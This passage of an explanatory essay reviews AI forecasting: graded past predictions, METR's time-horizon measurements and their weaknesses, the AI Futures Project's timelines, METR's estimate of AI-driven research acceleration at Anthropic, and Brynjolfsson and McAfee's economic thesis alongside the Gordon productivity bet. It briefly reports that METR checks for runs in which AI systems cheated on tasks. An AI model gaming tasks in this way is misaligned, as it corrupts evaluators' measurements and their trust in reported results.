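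| Score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Median LEAP expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person | Median LEAP expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
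| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Some rows are less reliable than others. A reader of the LEAP report pointed out that the programming score came from only 15 problems, each worth almost seven percentage points, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%.

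The largest miss was in mathematics. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. A year earlier, the combined forecast for the same task had been about 2050. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation of OpenAI's result could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

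LEAP's experts had come closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help solve it, by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having a new insight. Armstrong and Sotala drew the same distinction when they called insight impossible to schedule. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the result. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

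A median of 2054 means a 50% chance that the event comes before then, so an early arrival doesn't by itself refute the forecast. The forecast should be judged by how much probability the researchers gave to the first two years, which was probably very little, since the median was thirty years away. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes AI researchers' past estimates as generally too pessimistic about progress, and gives the writing of simple Python programs as an example from the 2022 survey.

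Several of Todd's misses had the same cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low. He also misjudged what a small score meant. When progress is exponential, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts then improved.

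### Who was closest

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, though only slightly. What they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

Predictions can score worse when they are held strictly to their stated dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that grades well-known predictions this way, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as missed. One was an old claim that radiologists would become obsolete. The other three came from company leaders and were due by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents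 would join the workforce. The one correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Todd and the website disagree less than it seems. If a prediction comes true a year late, the website scores it as a miss, while Todd considers it nearly right. The website also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are unlikely to be typical. For a government that needs four years to put a rule in place, an error of a year is fairly small, and safer than a forecast that is decades too slow. The leaders' most important forecast is still open. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI 2027* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

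*AI 2027* has been one of the most accurate forecasts so far, although many readers thought it extreme. It is a detailed scenario of rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, set around the year its authors thought most likely for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. By the project's own estimate, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, so developments it predicted would take 18 months have taken about 20 to 26. But even this scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

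Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Even people who were badly wrong about what AI could do over the same period got this right.

### From test scores to AGI dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the institute set up its 2022 tournament partly to learn whether accuracy on questions that would resolve sooner is a guide to whose AGI dates to trust. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave 20.5% and the experts 45.5%, though no more than fifteen experts answered. The two groups did about equally well overall on the questions that now have known answers, so their scores are little help in choosing between the two figures.

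A good score from a period of fast progress may also reflect temperament more than skill. Someone who always expects fast progress will outscore a more careful forecaster while progress is fast, and will keep making the same forecasts after it slows. To distinguish skill from temperament, the institute would need results from a period when progress slowed, and it did not slow in the last eighteen months.

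AGI also requires much more than high scores on mathematics and programming tests, where a computer can often check the answer. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including many in which it is hard to say what a good answer is. Fast progress on tests is weaker evidence about AI's ability in those occupations, as the forecasts for the economy suggest.

Still, the misses should move AGI dates somewhat, and LEAP's answers suggest roughly how much. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030 and, if AGI arrived this century, expected it in 2050, twenty years later. The superforecasters' dates were 2028 and 2047, a gap of nineteen years. If AI reaches the eight-hour milestone in 2027, an expert who keeps the twenty-year gap will expect AGI in 2047, only three years earlier than before.

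The forecast therefore depends mostly on the length of the gap, which can't yet be checked against any question with a known answer. An expert could be wrong about every benchmark and right about the twenty-year gap, or the reverse. Lifland and colleagues in effect predict a very short gap, because they expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and speed up everything that follows. According to 80,000 Hours, when AI Impacts asked in 2023 about AI doing an AI researcher's job, the median answer was a 5% chance by 2033.

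## Extrapolating measured progress

A forecaster can measure something that has grown steadily, extend the trend, and work out when it will reach a level that matters, instead of asking people for a date. This makes the assumptions explicit, so anyone can change one and see how far the date moves. The most important assumptions are how fast the trend will continue and what level counts as arrival.

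### Biological anchors

The best-known early attempt used computing power. In a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, and used biology to estimate how much computation the training would take. A human brain does the equivalent of perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> basic operations a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds to grow up and learn a profession, which gives a low estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The high estimate, about 10<sup>41</sup>, was the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which were based on how much training a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain would need.

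Cotra then lowered the computation requirement a little each year to allow for better algorithms, and forecast how much computation a company could buy as chips became cheaper and budgets grew. Transformative AI becomes affordable when a company can buy the required amount. Cotra's median date for this was about 2050. More aggressive assumptions moved the median to 2040, and more conservative ones moved it to 2080.

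The highest anchor is 10<sup>17</sup> times the lowest, so the date depended heavily on how Cotra weighted the anchors, which was a matter of judgement. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because a lower bar, AI that could automate AI research, now seemed enough to be transformative. A more basic limitation was that the model tracked the inputs to AI development because there was no good measure of the resulting capabilities in 2020.

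### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR starts with a set of tasks, now 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and a computer can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs the AI six times on every task and checks for runs in which the AI cheated. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In its simplest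 form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which (t/h)<sup>b</sup> equals one quarter. If b were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks can differ widely from it. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which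 would be more useful for jobs where mistakes have serious consequences, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

METR then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current tasks, gives a doubling time of 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

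### What could be wrong with the measurements

Some of that speed comes from the choice of tasks. On the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Switching to the newer set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered an early GPT-4 version's horizon by 57%, which made the slope steeper.

The larger problem is with the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the set that should take a person eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the other 26. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The next month METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper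 limit on what the model could do. Results can also depend heavily on how METR detects and counts cheating, as METR (2026) found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time might also be wrong, but the blogger couldn't test for this bias.

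Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty, while above thirty minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and 2025, which may explain some of the fast growth in those years. Forecasters should therefore be wary of projecting that growth onto longer tasks.

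### From three hours to a month

The longest 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. Suppose the target is AI that can complete a working month of software work, about 167 hours, at the same success rate. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/3.1, or about 54, which is log<sub>2</sub> 54 = 5.75 doublings. That takes 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 40 months if it doubles every seven.

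Someone else might reasonably insist on a working year (2,000 hours, or 9.33 doublings), since a month is short for a research project.

| Task length at 80% success | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 23 months: April 2028 | 40 months: September 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 37 months: June 2029 | 65 months: October 2031 |

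Moving from the faster trend to the slower one delays the date by 17 months if the bar is a working month, and by 28 months if it is a working year. Raising the bar from a month to a year delays the date by 14 months on the faster trend and 25 on the slower. The choice of bar therefore matters about as much as the choice of trend, but METR's data are relevant only to the trend, and most arguments about the forecast are also about the trend.

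The forecast date also depends on the success rate required. At 50% success, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is only 3.8 doublings from there, and the faster trend would reach it in May 2027, eleven months earlier than at 80%. Errors in estimating how long tasks take people matter less than the choice of trend or success rate. If every horizon were 2.3 times too long, the dates would slip by five months on the faster trend and eight on the slower.

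If a rule takes four years to put in place, three of the four dates in the table are already too close. Only the October 2031 date leaves time to decide, and the decision would have to be made by October 2027. This assumes that the rule has to be ready when AI can do a month or a year of software work, which is well short of AGI, and that the trend will hold for several more years.

Growth in the time horizon may speed up or slow down. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so each further doubling may require less new skill than the last, and the horizon may grow faster than exponentially. But *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. Companies had been spending little on it, so they could increase that spending very quickly.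 Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing power, its share of computing can't keep rising at that rate and its use can grow only as fast as the total. The essay therefore predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

So far, forecasters who hedged between the fast and slow trends have been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, came out within weeks. Cotra did not take that estimate literally, but by early March considered the forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

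### When AI speeds up AI research

A straight extrapolation leaves out the possibility that AI will change its own rate of progress. The AI Futures Project built its AI Futures Model to include this. Better AI writes code faster, so a company can run more experiments with the same staff. Later systems also get better at choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill called research taste. The experiments lead to better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of computing power and make the next AI better still. The model tracks this through effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for algorithm quality.

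Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This is followed by a superhuman AI researcher and, finally, an AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The original model used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, so the modellers had to choose what horizon to require. They have been open about how much their dates depend on that choice. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He also shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months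 to four. With new data from METR, his median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030.

By August the modellers were less happy with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They preferred coding uplift.

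The simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, meaning that programmers worked twice as fast with AI as without it, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He also estimated that the gain over working without AI, which is uplift minus one, doubles every five months. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings and takes 21 months, until May 2028.

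The inputs are less reliable than the arithmetic. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figure was too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less willing to take part. Staff surveys are also weak evidence. When Anthropic used one in a risk report in February, METR (2026) objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. Lifland and colleagues correctly reply that a constant bias would not affect the growth rate, but the bias may change over time.

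Revenue trends can also mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. This growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, came to make up more of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year.

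The modellers found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates in August, but they still disagreed with one another. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance of it arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. These forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed.

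The modellers also compared events with *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario, in which a leading company automates its coding early in 2027, then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In April they estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August they estimated 70–90%. They were assessing their own work, but their finding that events were behind the scenario was not favourable to it.

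### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In November METR published the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

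METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The public part of the case for this estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical method behind the index, which combines many tests into a single scale because any one test soon saturates. Scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

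The estimate is sensitive to how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Unreleased models matter too. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could believe there had been one jump, with the Mythos models, and no change in the underlying rate.

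METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. The forecasts that followed depend heavily on this guess, because an acceleration from more chips or staff would not reinforce itself in the same way.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted this evidence, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it was unable to discuss. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

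The redactions make the conclusion harder to use, but they are a poor reason to dismiss it. METR had previously criticised Anthropic's evidence, and it disagreed with the company again on the same day, arguing in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that by July Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold for accelerated research. Readers who trust METR can reasonably take "about twice as fast" as the central estimate, while those who want to rely only on public evidence should probably use a lower figure and a wider range.

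### How one report moved the forecast

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast within a week. If AI is responsible for 80% of the speed-up in an index rising at 1.9 times its old rate, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues adopted that figure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. By the same estimate, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although events in general had been running behind the scenario. Other forecasters were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates the AI Futures Project had relied on in August, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

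Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extending the recent growth in research taste gave July or September 2027. The trend in how much of its research Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and the trend in staff reports of uplift gave mid 2028. They also reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. They drew on these results for their forecast of 2027, and they called for an industry-wide pause.

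The close agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on data from a single company. The February date is the least reliable. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than one run in 25 had reached such a pace by November, so the filtered forecast relies on runs that its author had considered very unlikely. Either something improbable has happened or the model is wrong, and keeping only the runs that fit assumes the former. The modellers looked for errors but reached no firm conclusion. Adding a second condition, that the speed-up in May had been only 1.2, moved the dates later.

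Cotra's forecasts have changed even more since 2020. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report, and the critics dispute whether the acceleration compounds.

### Bottlenecks

Faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding holds it back. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, describes a limiting case in which programmers spend half their time on code and half on work that AI can't speed up, such as deciding what to build, and neither is useful without the other. Even if the code became instant, output could at most double, so a 20-fold uplift in coding could leave research no more than twice as fast. In general, if a share s of the work stays at its old speed, the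 total speed-up can't exceed 1/s.

Computing power may be a tighter constraint than staff time. Researchers test ideas by training models, so an AI that proposes ten times as many experiments is little help if the company has chips for only a few more. The AI Futures Model partly accounts for this constraint, which is why Lifland and colleagues insist that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

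METR's result counts against the strictest versions of the argument. If computing power already prevented AI from speeding up research, AI could not have caused most of a doubling in pace. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much further progress could accelerate before one of them limits it.

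### Work that a computer can't check

METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic score, while most jobs have neither. AI does worse on METR's messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running a test on it. METR also times people who, like new employees, start each task without background, so a two-hour task may take much less time for someone who already knows the project. For these reasons, METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

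The gap may also persist because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer at once. A choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong, so a model has little to practise on.

METR tried to measure this in its latest update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this failure is directly relevant to forecasts that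 AI will soon do all of that research.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that work inside AI companies shows a much larger gap. Naam compares the benchmark trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. The extrapolated 80% horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend implied.

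These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam's 26.7 hours was converted from scores on the Epoch index, and METR never measured it. Going from 3.1 hours in May to 26.7 in September would take three doublings in about four months, far faster than any trend METR has reported. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that no AI could fulfill. If a fifth of what staff ask for is impossible or too vague to act on, no AI can reach 80% on tasks of any length. The comparison also includes little from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Still, the slow growth of OpenAI's figure is harder to explain away, because impossible requests should lower both the June and October figures.

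A small experiment offers some evidence that newer models speed up research, at least on well-defined tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. However, a program's speed is easy to check by timing it, so the result doesn't show whether newer models help as much in deciding which program to write.

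If skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement, the dates in the table may be too late, because AI will speed up its own development. If it does not, AI may reach the working-month mark in software on schedule, while most other work takes much longer to automate. METR has seen similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is more than two years at four months per doubling and almost four years at seven months.

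## Forecasting economic change: the thesis of Brynjolfsson and McAfee

Trends in what AI can do are not enough to predict when it will affect jobs and output, because those effects also depend on how firms and public bodies use it. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT, made the best-known forecast of these effects, first in a short book, *Race Against the Machine* (2011), and then at length in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). Economists now have more than a decade of data to check the forecast against, but they still disagree about the size and timing of the effects.

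### Machines that do mental work

*Race Against the Machine* came out when American output had recovered from the 2008 financial crisis but employment had not. Some economists blamed weak demand, and others thought innovation had slowed. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that innovation was so fast that many workers and institutions could not keep up.

The second book puts this into a longer history. In a set of lecture slides, *Prospects for Growth in the Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson (2015) summarizes the idea by saying that changing the world takes a power system, to move or transform things, and a control system, to decide where and how. The steam engine and its successors supplied power, but people still had to control them, so the machines mostly made human work more valuable. Computers supply control, and Brynjolfsson leaves open whether they will help or replace the people who used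 to provide it.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected fast progress because of three features of digital technology. Computing power grows exponentially. Digital goods cost almost nothing to copy, so once someone has digitized maps, books or speech, any number of programs can use them. And innovations can be combined. InfoQ's *Book Review* gives the book's example of the Web, which joined an existing network to a markup language and a simple program for displaying pages, none of them very new. On this view, inventions do not run out, because later inventors can build on each one.

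Brynjolfsson and McAfee call the gains "bounty" and their unequal division "spread". GDP misses some of the bounty, since a free video call home from a business trip may add nothing to it. The spread comes partly from markets in which the winner takes nearly everything. The best plumber can work only so many hours, which leaves customers for the second best, but everyone can use the best mapping app at once, so hardly anyone needs the tenth best. Brynjolfsson and McAfee answer people who blame American tax policy or the finance industry for inequality by saying that it had recently risen faster in Sweden, Finland and Germany than in the United States.

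MIT Better World repeats their comparison of Instagram with Kodak. Instagram was created by 14 people and soon approached a value of $1 billion, while Kodak, which had employed 145,000 people, collapsed almost as quickly. The comparison is exaggerated, because Instagram relied on phones and networks that many thousands of other people had made. But the argument doesn't depend on it. Brynjolfsson writes in his slides that there is "no economic law that everyone, or even most people, will benefit".

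### The chessboard and the self-driving car

Brynjolfsson and McAfee used an old story to explain why progress seemed so sudden. In it, the inventor of chess asks a king for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first 32 squares hold 2<sup>32</sup> − 1 grains, or about 4.3 billion. That is roughly 100 tonnes, which a king could supply. The whole board holds several hundred times the world's annual rice harvest.

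Ray Kurzweil had suggested that things change meaningfully in the second half of the chessboard, after 32 doublings. Brynjolfsson and McAfee started counting in 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis first listed information technology as a category of business investment, and assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months. Thirty-two doublings take 32 × 1.5 = 48 years, so computing reached the second half of the board in 2006. The next doubling, by the middle of 2007, added more computing power than the previous 48 years had.

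Every square, however, holds more grains than all the earlier squares combined. The fourth already holds eight, compared with seven on the first three, so the halfway line has no special mathematical significance. The date when computing reaches that line also depends on the inputs. With a doubling time of two years, it would have been 2022. ChatGPT came out that year by coincidence, which shows that a match between such a date and real events means little.

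The arithmetic is better at explaining why progress surprises people. Suppose a task becomes possible once computers reach a certain power. Fifteen years earlier, computers have about a thousandth of the power they need, and three years earlier they still have only a quarter. Someone who judges by what computers can already do sees decades of failure and then success within a few years.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's main example was the self-driving car. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane listed driving in traffic among the tasks computers were unlikely to take over, because nobody could write down all the rules a driver follows when turning across oncoming cars. That year, the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the desert, and every entrant failed within a few hours. By 2010 Google was testing its cars on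 public roads in California. Computing power had doubled only four times, a 16-fold increase, but engineers had also found ways to avoid writing the rules by hand, using laser scanners, detailed digital maps and programs that learn from data.

The cars also show how long it can take to turn a working prototype into a public service. Google's test cars had people behind the wheel, and the public couldn't hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat until about ten years later. Levy and Murnane were wrong about what was technically possible by 2010, but anyone who relied on them to predict the number of taxi drivers in 2015 would have done well.

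The chessboard analogy does not prove that machines will become intelligent. Transistors are an input, and if each further step in ability takes ten times as much computing, exponential growth in chips produces only steady growth in ability. The book also shows how hard it is to forecast AI. It described the AI of its day as having only "an artificial resemblance" to intelligence, and InfoQ points out that it just missed deep learning, the method behind most progress since. Brynjolfsson and McAfee did pick the right inputs, since deep learning relies on cheap computing and digitised data.

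Exponential growth in computing does not guarantee exponential economic growth either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that US growth stayed on trend from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years: 2004, when the housing boom was starting, and 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

### Gordon's wager

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the great advances are behind us. As Knowledge at Wharton describes his view, the biggest changes came in the last two centuries, such as the move from candles to electric light in homes, and later gains only refined them. As evidence, Gordon points to US output per hour, which grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. He regards the earlier boom as a one-off. His colleague Joel Mokyr replies that science and technology now work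 together closely enough to produce things nobody had imagined, such as gene editing.

Gordon and Brynjolfsson have a bet on productivity growth in the 2020s, and McAfee quotes its terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026). Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in US private nonfarm business averages over 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon thought this unlikely because growth in the 2010s had averaged only 1.1%.

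Brynjolfsson is ahead. On 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth since the end of 2019 at 2.3% a year. That covers six and three-quarter years of the ten, so Gordon wins only if growth averages about 0.8% a year or less for the rest of the decade.

Such a drop would be unusual but possible. The Economic Policy Institute's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* tested forecasts that assume the next five years will resemble the past, and found that they missed by roughly one percentage point on average. For Gordon to win, such a forecast would have to miss by about one and a half points. As of August 2026, the 14 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning, which seems a little low given the latest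 figures.

If Brynjolfsson wins, it will count against Gordon's pessimism, but it won't show that AI caused the faster growth. According to University of Chicago economist Syverson (2026), productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, and the acceleration began while investment in AI was still small. The pandemic had also led people to change jobs and start businesses, which may have helped. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), likewise concludes that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI.

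McAfee reports that the economist Daniel Rock has a different explanation. Rock thinks the effects of the machine learning of the 2010s are starting to appear in the statistics, and that the effects of generative AI are still to come. McAfee, Brynjolfsson and Rock founded a company that helps firms adopt AI, so they have a commercial interest in this explanation being right.

Syverson looked for AI's influence by comparing sectors. Those that had adopted more AI by 2025 contributed more to the acceleration, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. It more than doubled when he left out retail, which had sped up a lot while using little AI. He calls this "thin statistical ice".

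### The J-curve

Slow productivity growth alongside impressive technology is an old puzzle. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth slowed after 2004, and Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculated that if it had continued at its earlier rate, US GDP at the end of 2019 would have been about $4.2 trillion higher.

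Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, consider several explanations for why productivity growth has slowed despite advances in AI. Hopes for AI may prove false, as did the hope that nuclear power would be too cheap to meter. Statistics may miss the benefits of free digital services, but they missed many benefits of earlier technologies too, and several studies found that mismeasurement explains little of the slowdown. A few firms may capture the gains and waste resources fighting over them. They favour a fourth explanation, that the gains take time because firms must first reorganise to use the new technology.

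They call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI. Sales fall by 10% while the hours worked stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten people have made something valuable, but accountants rarely count a better procedure as output, as they would a new office building. Once the new procedure is in use and sales rise, the statistics overstate productivity growth, because they count the whole gain as productivity even though part of it is a return on the earlier investment.

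Syverson writes that the period of understatement may have lasted well over a decade with earlier technologies. Brynjolfsson's slides suggest a reason. In them, computers themselves account for only 10% of the investment in computerisation, complementary technology for 15% and organisational changes for 75%.

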